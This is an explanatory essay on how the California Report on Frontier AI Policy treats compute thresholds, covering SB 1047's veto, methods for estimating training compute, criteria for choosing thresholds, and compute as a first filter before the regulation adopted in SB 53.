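# The California Frontier AI Policy Report on Compute Thresholds, and How Far SB 53 Followed It

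## What was the working group asked, and what is a compute threshold?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), examines how California might govern the most capable AI models. A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published it on 17 June 2025. The report covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. It focuses on frontier models, which it defines as the most capable foundation models at a given time. One chapter, about four pages long, considers which models and companies a law should cover. Lawmakers had mostly decided this by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model and placing heavier duties on developers whose models exceed a set number. The working group concluded that this count should not be the only test and that, if lawmakers use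 it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for picking out models or developers for closer scrutiny. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced on 29 September that Newsom had signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it.

The argument behind the chapter began with an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed.

### SB 1047 and the veto

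State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, holds the final text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The "critical harms" the bill aimed to prevent included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or cause at least $500 million in damage. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make it possible to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

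These duties applied only to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that much computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that trained a covered model further, which is known as fine-tuning, became responsible for a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Bommasani and colleagues present the bill as an alternative to thresholds based on computation. They mention only the $100 million test and leave out the 10^26 figure, which SB 53 later adopted.

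*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, shows that an early version of the bill used the operation count alone to decide which models it covered. By June 2024 the bill also had a $100 million threshold, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) when answering complaints that the bill was onerous. The committee estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence. It doubted that this number would stay suitable for long. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous. Alternatively, 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator while models a thousand times larger were in circulation. The committee's amendments therefore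 let a state agency reset the operation count from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold, which only the Legislature could lower.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and explained why in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He described the choice between regulating by the cost and number of computations and regulating by a system's actual risks as key to the debate, and he argued against the first approach. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, without considering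 whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

Newsom thus objected both that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much. These objections are consistent, because the bill used computation as a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure, and a poor proxy errs in both directions. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, refused to believe that the bill's narrowness was the real reason for the veto, since a bill that reached smaller models would have been more likely to be vetoed. This is plausible as a reading of the politics, but it doesn't answer the objection. The bill's defenders could reply that the agency would have been free to lower the operation count, but a cheap specialized model would still have cost less than the required $100 million, whatever count the agency chose.

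### The commission

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. On the day of the veto, he asked three academics to help the state develop workable guardrails, starting from an analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named them as Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The request did not mention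 thresholds, but the veto message had raised the question, so a report on guardrails would almost have to address it.

The three took the name Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In December 2024 they published *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), which scheduled a draft for the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer. They kept to this schedule, and the draft came out on 18 March 2025. *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, invited comments on the draft, and more than 60 responses arrived. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, and some twenty others advised, drafted and edited. All of them wrote as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

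The report takes no position for or against any particular bill. It offers principles that legislators could use on evidence, transparency, the reporting of harmful incidents and, lastly, thresholds. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, told the news site CalMatters that the draft mostly urged California to wait and see, and left lawmakers with little direction. Wiener, who was already working on SB 53, a smaller successor to his vetoed bill, was more positive and said his office was considering which recommendations it could incorporate. By the time the final version appeared, Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the report as part of the state's response.

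### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People often confuse this total with operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. The legal blog Inside Global Tech, for example, gave the SB 1047 figure as a rate per second. The figure is a total, so a developer could reach it in a few months on a very large cluster of chips or in many years on a small one.

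For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total. A model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text that developers have cut into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. For each token, the computer first runs a forward pass through the model to produce a prediction. In that pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. A backward pass then works out how to change every parameter to reduce the error, and costs about twice as much, so four more. Both *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on forecasting how models improve with scale, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, reach a factor of six by this route:

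training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. A developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters in the formula. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the estimate would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, though the model's total size would not change.

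Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. In one example, a language model takes 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, or about 23,000 chips running for 100 days. SB 1047 would have applied its threshold only to models that passed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. Spread over 56 million chip-hours, $100 million is about $1.78 an hour, so if the hourly market price of an H100 fell below that, a model could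 pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill.

Neither method settles which computation belongs in the total. Developers now follow the initial training run over a body of text with fine-tuning, and often with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates compute separately for each stage. In its reinforcement learning stage, each generated token takes about two operations per parameter to produce, two more for a comparison with a reference copy of the model, and six to learn from. The total is about ten, compared with six in ordinary training.

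Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission tells developers to generally count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 is included. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. When a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, the Commission also excludes the computation that went into the stronger model.

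Even with agreed rules, the result is approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. Outsiders know much less, and Epoch AI gives a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction even for estimates it labels "confident". For the 400-billion-parameter example, that means a range from 1.2 × 10^25 to just under 1.1 × 10^26, so an outside observer could not be sure whether the model was above the 10^26 threshold.

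### From a measurement to a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds the value to more regulatory scrutiny than whoever does not. In their example, the quantity is training compute and the value is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Such rules are common in other fields of law. For instance, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and federal labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. Bommasani and colleagues found that, as of January 2025, thresholds specific to AI had mostly used one quantity, training compute.

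The report names two precedents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure that Wiener also used in SB 1047. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is at more than three times the EU threshold but well below the American one.

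## How does the report say a threshold should be chosen?

Bommasani and colleagues start from proportionality, the principle that the duties a law places on an organization should match the risk the organization poses. The organization should have the resources to carry out these duties, and they shouldn't be so heavy that they curb innovation. The United States and 29 other governments committed to considering this approach for AI when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a 2023 summit in Britain. A legislator who accepts the principle still has to decide which companies get which duties, usually by setting a threshold.

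A threshold is a crude tool, as Bommasani and colleagues admit. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold divides models into two groups. If it were set at 10^26 operations, a model trained with slightly less would escape duties that apply to a nearly identical model trained with slightly more. A threshold also has to use something measurable, which may be only loosely related to the danger. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the working group on its March draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) reply that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is also somewhat arbitrary, and governments set speed limits anyway. That answers the complaint about a sharp cutoff, but not the one about measurement, because speed is itself a cause of danger on the road and the police can measure it directly. For AI, the harder problem is what to measure, and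 most of the chapter deals with it.

### Four families of threshold

Developers of foundation models differ in their size, corporate status and location. Their models differ in the money, data and energy they take to build, what they can do, how developers release them and who uses them. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four groups and compare each with a rule from another field of law.

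A developer-level threshold is based on characteristics of the company. A law could, for example, reduce the duties of companies with few employees, which may lack the staff to comply. Federal workplace safety rules similarly give businesses with at most ten employees a partial exemption from keeping logs of work-related injuries and illnesses.

A cost-level threshold, such as training compute or the $100 million test in SB 1047, measures what goes into building the model. The comparison is with the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit for certain kinds of plant, such as chemical plants, if they emit or could emit 100 tons of regulated pollutants a year, and for other plants at 250 tons. The comparison is weak because the pollutants themselves cause the harm that the law exists to limit, while the computation in a training run harms nobody. But because the permit rule covers what a plant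 *could* emit, officials can apply it before the plant runs, just as a developer can estimate training compute before training begins.

A model-level threshold measures what the finished model can do. Lawmakers could require tests of how well models find flaws in software, and place heavier duties on developers of models that might help with cyberattacks. Federal law similarly limits lead in products for children aged 12 and under to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. An AI threshold of this kind is harder to apply, because laboratories have settled ways to measure lead but not dangerous capabilities. The lead rule also caps what a product may contain, while crossing an AI threshold, as Bommasani and colleagues define it, only brings more scrutiny.

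An impact-level threshold is based on what happens after a model is released. If many businesses use one model, its failure could disrupt all of them, so a law could set the threshold by the number of commercial users. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly applies stricter rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters as well as the amount. A model that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care can do serious harm with far fewer users, and a threshold based only on user numbers would not cover it.

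### Matching the measure to the purpose

By default, Bommasani and colleagues recommend, lawmakers should choose the quantity that matches what the law is for. They apply this to three purposes.

Suppose first that a legislature wants to encourage startups by exempting companies that can't afford the lawyers and staff needed to comply. Head count or revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies those are. Neither measures the model's risks, so the exemption would also cover a tiny company with a dangerous model. A legislature that cares mainly about startups might accept this.

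If the aim is to prevent misuse, such as cyberattacks, the threshold should depend on whether a model has the relevant capability. The law would then sort models by the results of risk evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. A small specialized model with dangerous capabilities would face the heavier duties, even if a huge model without them did not. This would address one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

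Downstream impact, meaning how widely and for what purposes people use a model after its release, is the natural measure for a law against large-scale disruption. A threshold based on it would cover a mediocre model that thousands of hospitals relied on, but not a far more capable one that few people had used, at least until its use spread.

Training compute is not the natural choice for any of these purposes. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate cost-level thresholds with a law that covers only capital-intensive models because of concern about barriers to competition. Lawmakers who have used training compute have used it as a proxy for some mixture of capability, potential for misuse and later harm. A safety law with a compute threshold therefore departs from the default rule, and its defenders have to justify it on practical grounds. Heim and Koessler (2024) do this in *Training Compute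 Thresholds*, which recommends compute as an initial filter but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk.

The California report treats impact as the right measure only if the law is about impact, but some of the people who worked on it had earlier taken a firmer position. In December 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a proposal by Bommasani and four others, including Daniel Ho and Percy Liang, who later became senior advisors on the California report (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The five argued that impact is the core reason for governments to scrutinize a model, and that the Act's heavier duties should depend on demonstrated impact. They offered other measures as a fallback in case nobody found a satisfactory way to measure impact in time.

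The default rule is less useful when a law has several purposes. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, but its $100 million test was also a response to complaints that the bill was onerous. No single quantity measures both how dangerous a model is and how much regulation its developer can bear. Arnold and Bernardo suggest handling these separately. Lawmakers could exempt small businesses explicitly, or require them to report but not to run the same evaluations as large companies. They could also release a developer from some duties if, after months of use, its model had not materially added to the risk in question. Arnold and Bernardo argue that debates about AI laws too often get stuck on whether a threshold is too burdensome for some group of companies, when changing the threshold is often not the best way to help that group.

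### Three practical criteria

A quantity that matches the purpose may still be unusable, so Bommasani and colleagues add three practical criteria.

*Determination time* is the point at which a developer can know whether a threshold applies to it. Developers can estimate training compute before training, and may already do so for budgeting. They can evaluate a finished model's risks only after training, and they learn its downstream impact only after release. Forecasts may help, but knowing early gives developers more time to prepare, and some duties make sense only if developers know in advance that they apply. SB 1047, for instance, required a safety protocol before training began. A developer could not have followed that rule if it applied only to models that later attracted a certain number of users.

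*Measurability* covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and how much people agree on the method. If companies and regulators dispute the method, they may still be arguing about it when the law is due to take effect.

*External verifiability* is whether someone other than the developer can check the measured quantity. Outsiders may be able to repeat a risk evaluation. To check training compute, they may need to monitor the computers the developer uses, and they may have no way to check the size of a private training dataset.

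Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the criteria but don't rate every family of thresholds against them. The table extends their remarks to all four families. Its entries for head count and revenue are based on records that companies ordinarily keep.

| Family | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (head count, revenue) | Before training, though the figures change from year to year | Good, once the law settles whether contractors and affiliates count | Good for a regulator with access to payroll and accounts; often poor for the public |
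| Cost (training compute) | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly good, with disputes over which computation to include | Partial; operators of data centers may be able to check |
| Model (risk evaluations) | After development | Poor, because experts disagree on which tests to trust | Potentially good, if outsiders have access to the model and the tests |
| Impact (users and uses) | After release | Mixed; uses are harder to track than paying customers | Partial, and poorest for models that anyone can download |

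The measures most closely tied to harm tend to become available last. Head count and training compute are available early but are less informative about what a model will do. A legislator who wants to influence how developers train their models has to rely on an early measure, even if a later one would fit the purpose better.

The 2023 proposal by Stanford CRFM shows how much measuring downstream impact depends on institutions that do not yet exist. It listed seven possible measures, including paying customers, applications built on a model, the users of those applications and queries to the model. The number of paying customers was the only one that every developer should know directly. Regulators could track three others, which concern high-risk applications, if everyone who registered such an application had to declare which foundation models it used. The remaining three would require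 cooperation between developers and distributors, or active monitoring of the market. Open models, which people can download and run themselves, are even harder to track. The proposal compared them to scientific papers, whose authors cannot see who uses their work but can count citations. That comparison holds only if people who build on a model declare it as reliably as scholars cite each other, and people who use a model for fraud have reason to hide it.

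Arnold and Bernardo had asked the working group to add four criteria: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clearly companies can predict whether the law covers them, and how well the measure stays accurate over time. The final version still lists only three criteria. The omission is less serious because the default rule already deals with risk, determination time partly deals with clarity, and Bommasani and colleagues separately call for thresholds that officials can update. Circumvention remains the main gap. For example, a company near a head-count limit could hire contractors instead of employees, and none of the three criteria would count against a measure that allowed this. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute difficult to circumvent, although they acknowledge that distillation complicates this.

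Since no measure does well on every criterion, Bommasani and colleagues reject using one metric for all AI laws. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider more than training compute. Its Annex XIII lists criteria such as the number of parameters, dataset size, energy consumption, test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that the numerical thresholds miss. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric itself as well as adjust the threshold.

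### When companies decide for themselves

To support external verifiability, Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York City law on hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must publish the results and notify applicants. But the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its decisions.

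For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each search. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit, which is only a slightly higher rate than among all 391.

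The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, a situation in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from a case that the law does not cover. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

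Bommasani and colleagues infer from this that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. That goes a little further than the study, which found that outsiders could not tell whether the law was working. The study's sample was limited to employers likely to hire Cornell graduates, and the few that answered the emails may not have been typical.

Later research makes widespread evasion more plausible but doesn't prove it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for every published audit and had found 116 by November 2024. Those audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures overstates evasion, because tracking software does not always score or rank people, and a company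 that uses it may not hire in New York.

Weak enforcement is another possible explanation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. A clearer rule about which employers the law covers would not have fixed these enforcement problems.

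Almost every law leaves companies to judge first whether it applies to them, so a useful threshold lets someone else check that judgment afterwards. New York's threshold depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, which is hard for outsiders to establish. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it. Training compute is easier to check than New York's test because a regulator could compare the figure with a developer's records. The public would still face null compliance, because outside estimates of compute are too rough to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

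### Head count and revenue

Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical of developer-level thresholds than of the other three families. They consider generic ones, which ignore how the AI industry works, "generally undesirable". Small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as head count. A test of company size also may not separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business, so it could cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

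The strength of this objection to using head count depends on the number chosen. An exemption for companies with ten or fewer employees, like the one for injury logs, would not have applied to any of the four AI companies named. The objection is much stronger against a law that treated a large workforce as a sign of a developer's importance.

Bommasani and colleagues mention revenue alongside head count as a way to spare startups, but their examples of small AI companies concern head count. A company with a popular model can earn a great deal with few employees, so a revenue test could cover a successful AI laboratory that a head-count test would miss. However, a revenue test could miss a laboratory that trains a very capable model while earning almost nothing, because it has not yet started selling the model, gives it away, or is funded by investors or a parent company. A revenue test is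 also just as likely as a head-count test to cover large firms in other industries, since a supermarket chain trying out a small model could easily exceed the limit.

Lawmakers can solve the supermarket problem by covering only developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. The chain would then be exempt because it had not trained a large enough model. But a second condition can only narrow the law's coverage, so the laboratory with a powerful model and little revenue would be exempt too. That may be acceptable if the law is meant to protect startups, but it is hard to justify in a law meant to prevent catastrophes unless low-revenue developers keep some duties, such as the reporting requirements that Arnold and Bernardo suggest for smaller companies.

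## Why can training compute serve as a first filter?

The case for using training compute as a first filter is practical, since compute is not the natural measure for a safety law. Bommasani and colleagues say that there are "fairly authoritative" methods for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that organizations that run or monitor computing facilities may be able to check it. If a law uses compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, these strengths may matter more than how accurately compute reflects danger.

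### Measuring, timing and checking

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of estimating training compute, from the model and from the hardware. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula of six operations per parameter per token came within about 6% of a more detailed calculation.

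When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equaled six months' growth. An estimate with that margin of error can sort models by order of magnitude, but it can't settle a dispute about a model close to the threshold. There is also less agreement about which activities to count than about the arithmetic. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

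Developers can estimate training compute more confidently as training approaches. According to Erben and colleagues, they typically plan their computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead and the model's design 1 to 3 months ahead. They then run small experiments to see how performance improves with scale. By the last week or two before the main run, they have committed the chips and can say with high confidence whether the model will cross a threshold. The run itself usually takes two to six months. Heim and Koessler value knowing this early because some precautions, such as security against theft of the model, must be in place when training starts. An early estimate is less useful for judging danger, since there is no model to test yet. It also assumes that training has a definite beginning, and a developer that keeps updating the same model may cross a threshold gradually.

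In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count the need to monitor a developer's computing resources against compute when they introduce external verifiability, but a few paragraphs later they list the possibility of outside checks among compute's strengths. Both remarks can be true because they concern different outsiders. A cloud company that rented out the chips can check a developer's figure, but a journalist or a university researcher usually can't.

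Cloud companies already record much of what such a check needs, because for billing they track how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Erben and colleagues explain that these records can reveal a large training run and its maximum possible size, without exposing the model's design or data. However, the check is less useful if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, and a developer could split its work among several providers. Regulators may also lack the legal power to demand the records, especially from data centers in other jurisdictions.

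Alternatively, regulators could track who owns large clusters of chips. Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A list of these clusters would narrow down who could have trained a model above the threshold, though it would not show what anyone had trained.

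Without access to the chips, a regulator can ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a very large gap, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and reported 9 × 10^25 would be hard to catch this way. External verifiability is therefore a strength only if the law, or an agreement with cloud companies, gives someone access to the chips.

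### The 2024 case for compute

The California report draws on a paper by Heim and Koessler that lists six useful features of training compute. Three match the strengths above. The other three are that compute correlates with risk, that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, and that compute correlates with cost, so a threshold spares small developers.

The claim about risk depends on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower *loss*, a measure of their errors in predicting text. Researchers call this regular relationship a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, both because criminals can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that every correlation is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

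The link between loss and capability is especially uneven. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, a developer could not have inferred the new skill from the steady fall in loss. This makes compute a poor guide to what a particular model can do, but it is also a reason to test the largest models, since they are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

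Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Erben and colleagues found that compute still helps to predict average performance over many tasks, but not performance on individual ones. They concluded that capability had become less correlated with the compute used in *pre-training*, the long initial run over a large body of text, as developers relied more on other techniques. They still considered compute the best available proxy before a model's release. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, similarly predicted that the most advanced capabilities would keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute, even as compute became a worse measure of a given model's capability. A first filter can tolerate that worse measure as long as the most advanced capabilities keep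 appearing among those developers. Both judgments date from 2025, though, and forecasts in this field have become outdated quickly. Heim and Koessler had expected any change in the relationship between compute and capability to be gradual, while Erben and colleagues admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen how much compute developers would move out of pre-training.

One argument for a compute threshold is that it is hard to evade without weakening the model. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model, which is presumably also less dangerous. By contrast, a developer could evade a threshold based on test scores by training a model to do badly on the test while keeping its abilities. Heim and Koessler don't regard better training methods as evasion, since developers would adopt them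 anyway. But the argument holds only if the law counts whatever makes a model capable. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to find techniques that improve a model without adding to the official count. How hard a threshold is to evade therefore depends largely on the counting rules.

A high threshold also spares small developers without any test of company size. Assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, less than the European Commission's assumptions imply, and 10^25 about $7 million. Few startups and no ordinary university group can spend that on one model. This protection weakens if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1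 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $19 million four years later.

### Which computation counts

Bommasani and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2024) as one source on how to measure compute. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, so its members have an interest in rules that are easy to follow. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations.

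The Forum leaves out computation that adds nothing to the finished model. For example, developers often delete intermediate results during training to save memory, then recalculate them when needed. The Forum doesn't count these repeated calculations or the computation used for experimental versions that the developer abandons. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

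For a rough first estimate, the Frontier Model Forum also lets developers multiply the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed. Training language models typically achieves only 20% to 60% of that peak, according to Erben and colleagues, so this method overstates training compute by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 5. If this estimate is still below the threshold, the developer can rule the model out without a more careful calculation.

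Erben and colleagues follow many of the Forum's rules but start from a broader principle. They count all computation that directly adjusts the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took only about 10^11. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the total. Their principle counts both, because the games were useful mainly for training that program.

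The two sets of rules can give very different totals when a developer combines existing models. Suppose a company trains ten models with 10^25 operations each, joins them into one mixture-of-experts model and trains the result a little further. The Forum treats this as a single model "with all the resulting computation", slightly above 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, about 10^25, because they doubt that joining existing models creates many new capabilities. They concede that a company could exploit this to hide computation, but they knew of no evidence that any had. They are also more lenient about small items, and would not require detailed tracking of techniques that together account for less than 20% of the total unless a regulator asks for it.

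Sources also disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data. Erben and colleagues exclude it if other models could use the same data, while the European Commission's guidelines include it if the data is private. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimated this compute at about a quarter of the pre-training compute, which could be enough to move a model across a threshold.

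In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws described pre-training and that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, though it added 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring the compute again each time would be a burden. By 2025, DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, mostly to improve its reasoning. Heim and his new co-authors then recommended counting this later training by default. The earlier rule was easier to apply, but it would have missed a growing share of the training that made models capable.

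### Putting the cheap test first

A first filter uses a simple test to decide which cases need a more thorough one. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. Heim and Koessler want AI laws to work the same way. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model for dangerous capabilities. The test results, not the compute figure, would then determine which safeguards the developer had to adopt.

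This reflects a general rule that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are fairly light and easy to reverse. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions above the compute threshold, such as stronger security, if the developer could drop them once tests showed the model was safe. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. A biased hiring tool or a breach of privacy can do harm whatever the size of the model.

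Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, and a full set of tests costs $1 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If only 20 exceed the compute threshold, testing just those would cost $20 million, a saving of 98%. If ten of the 1,000 models are dangerous and nine of them are among the 20, the filter misses one. If only three are among the 20, the filter saves just as much money, but seven dangerous models go untested.

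Missing a dangerous model is therefore a much worse error than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model gets no test at all, while the harmless one only gets an unnecessary test. This is a reason to set a first filter low, though a lower threshold covers more models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced existing models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold at 10^26 would cover only models beyond that range, whose abilities were the hardest to predict. A threshold at 10^24 would leave a wide margin of safety but burden many developers of harmless models.

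Because training compute keeps growing, a fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues doubted that regulators could examine so many, and recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that it covered only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They could accept missing more models of concern because the European Commission can designate smaller models individually. A high threshold is riskier in a law that doesn't allow this.

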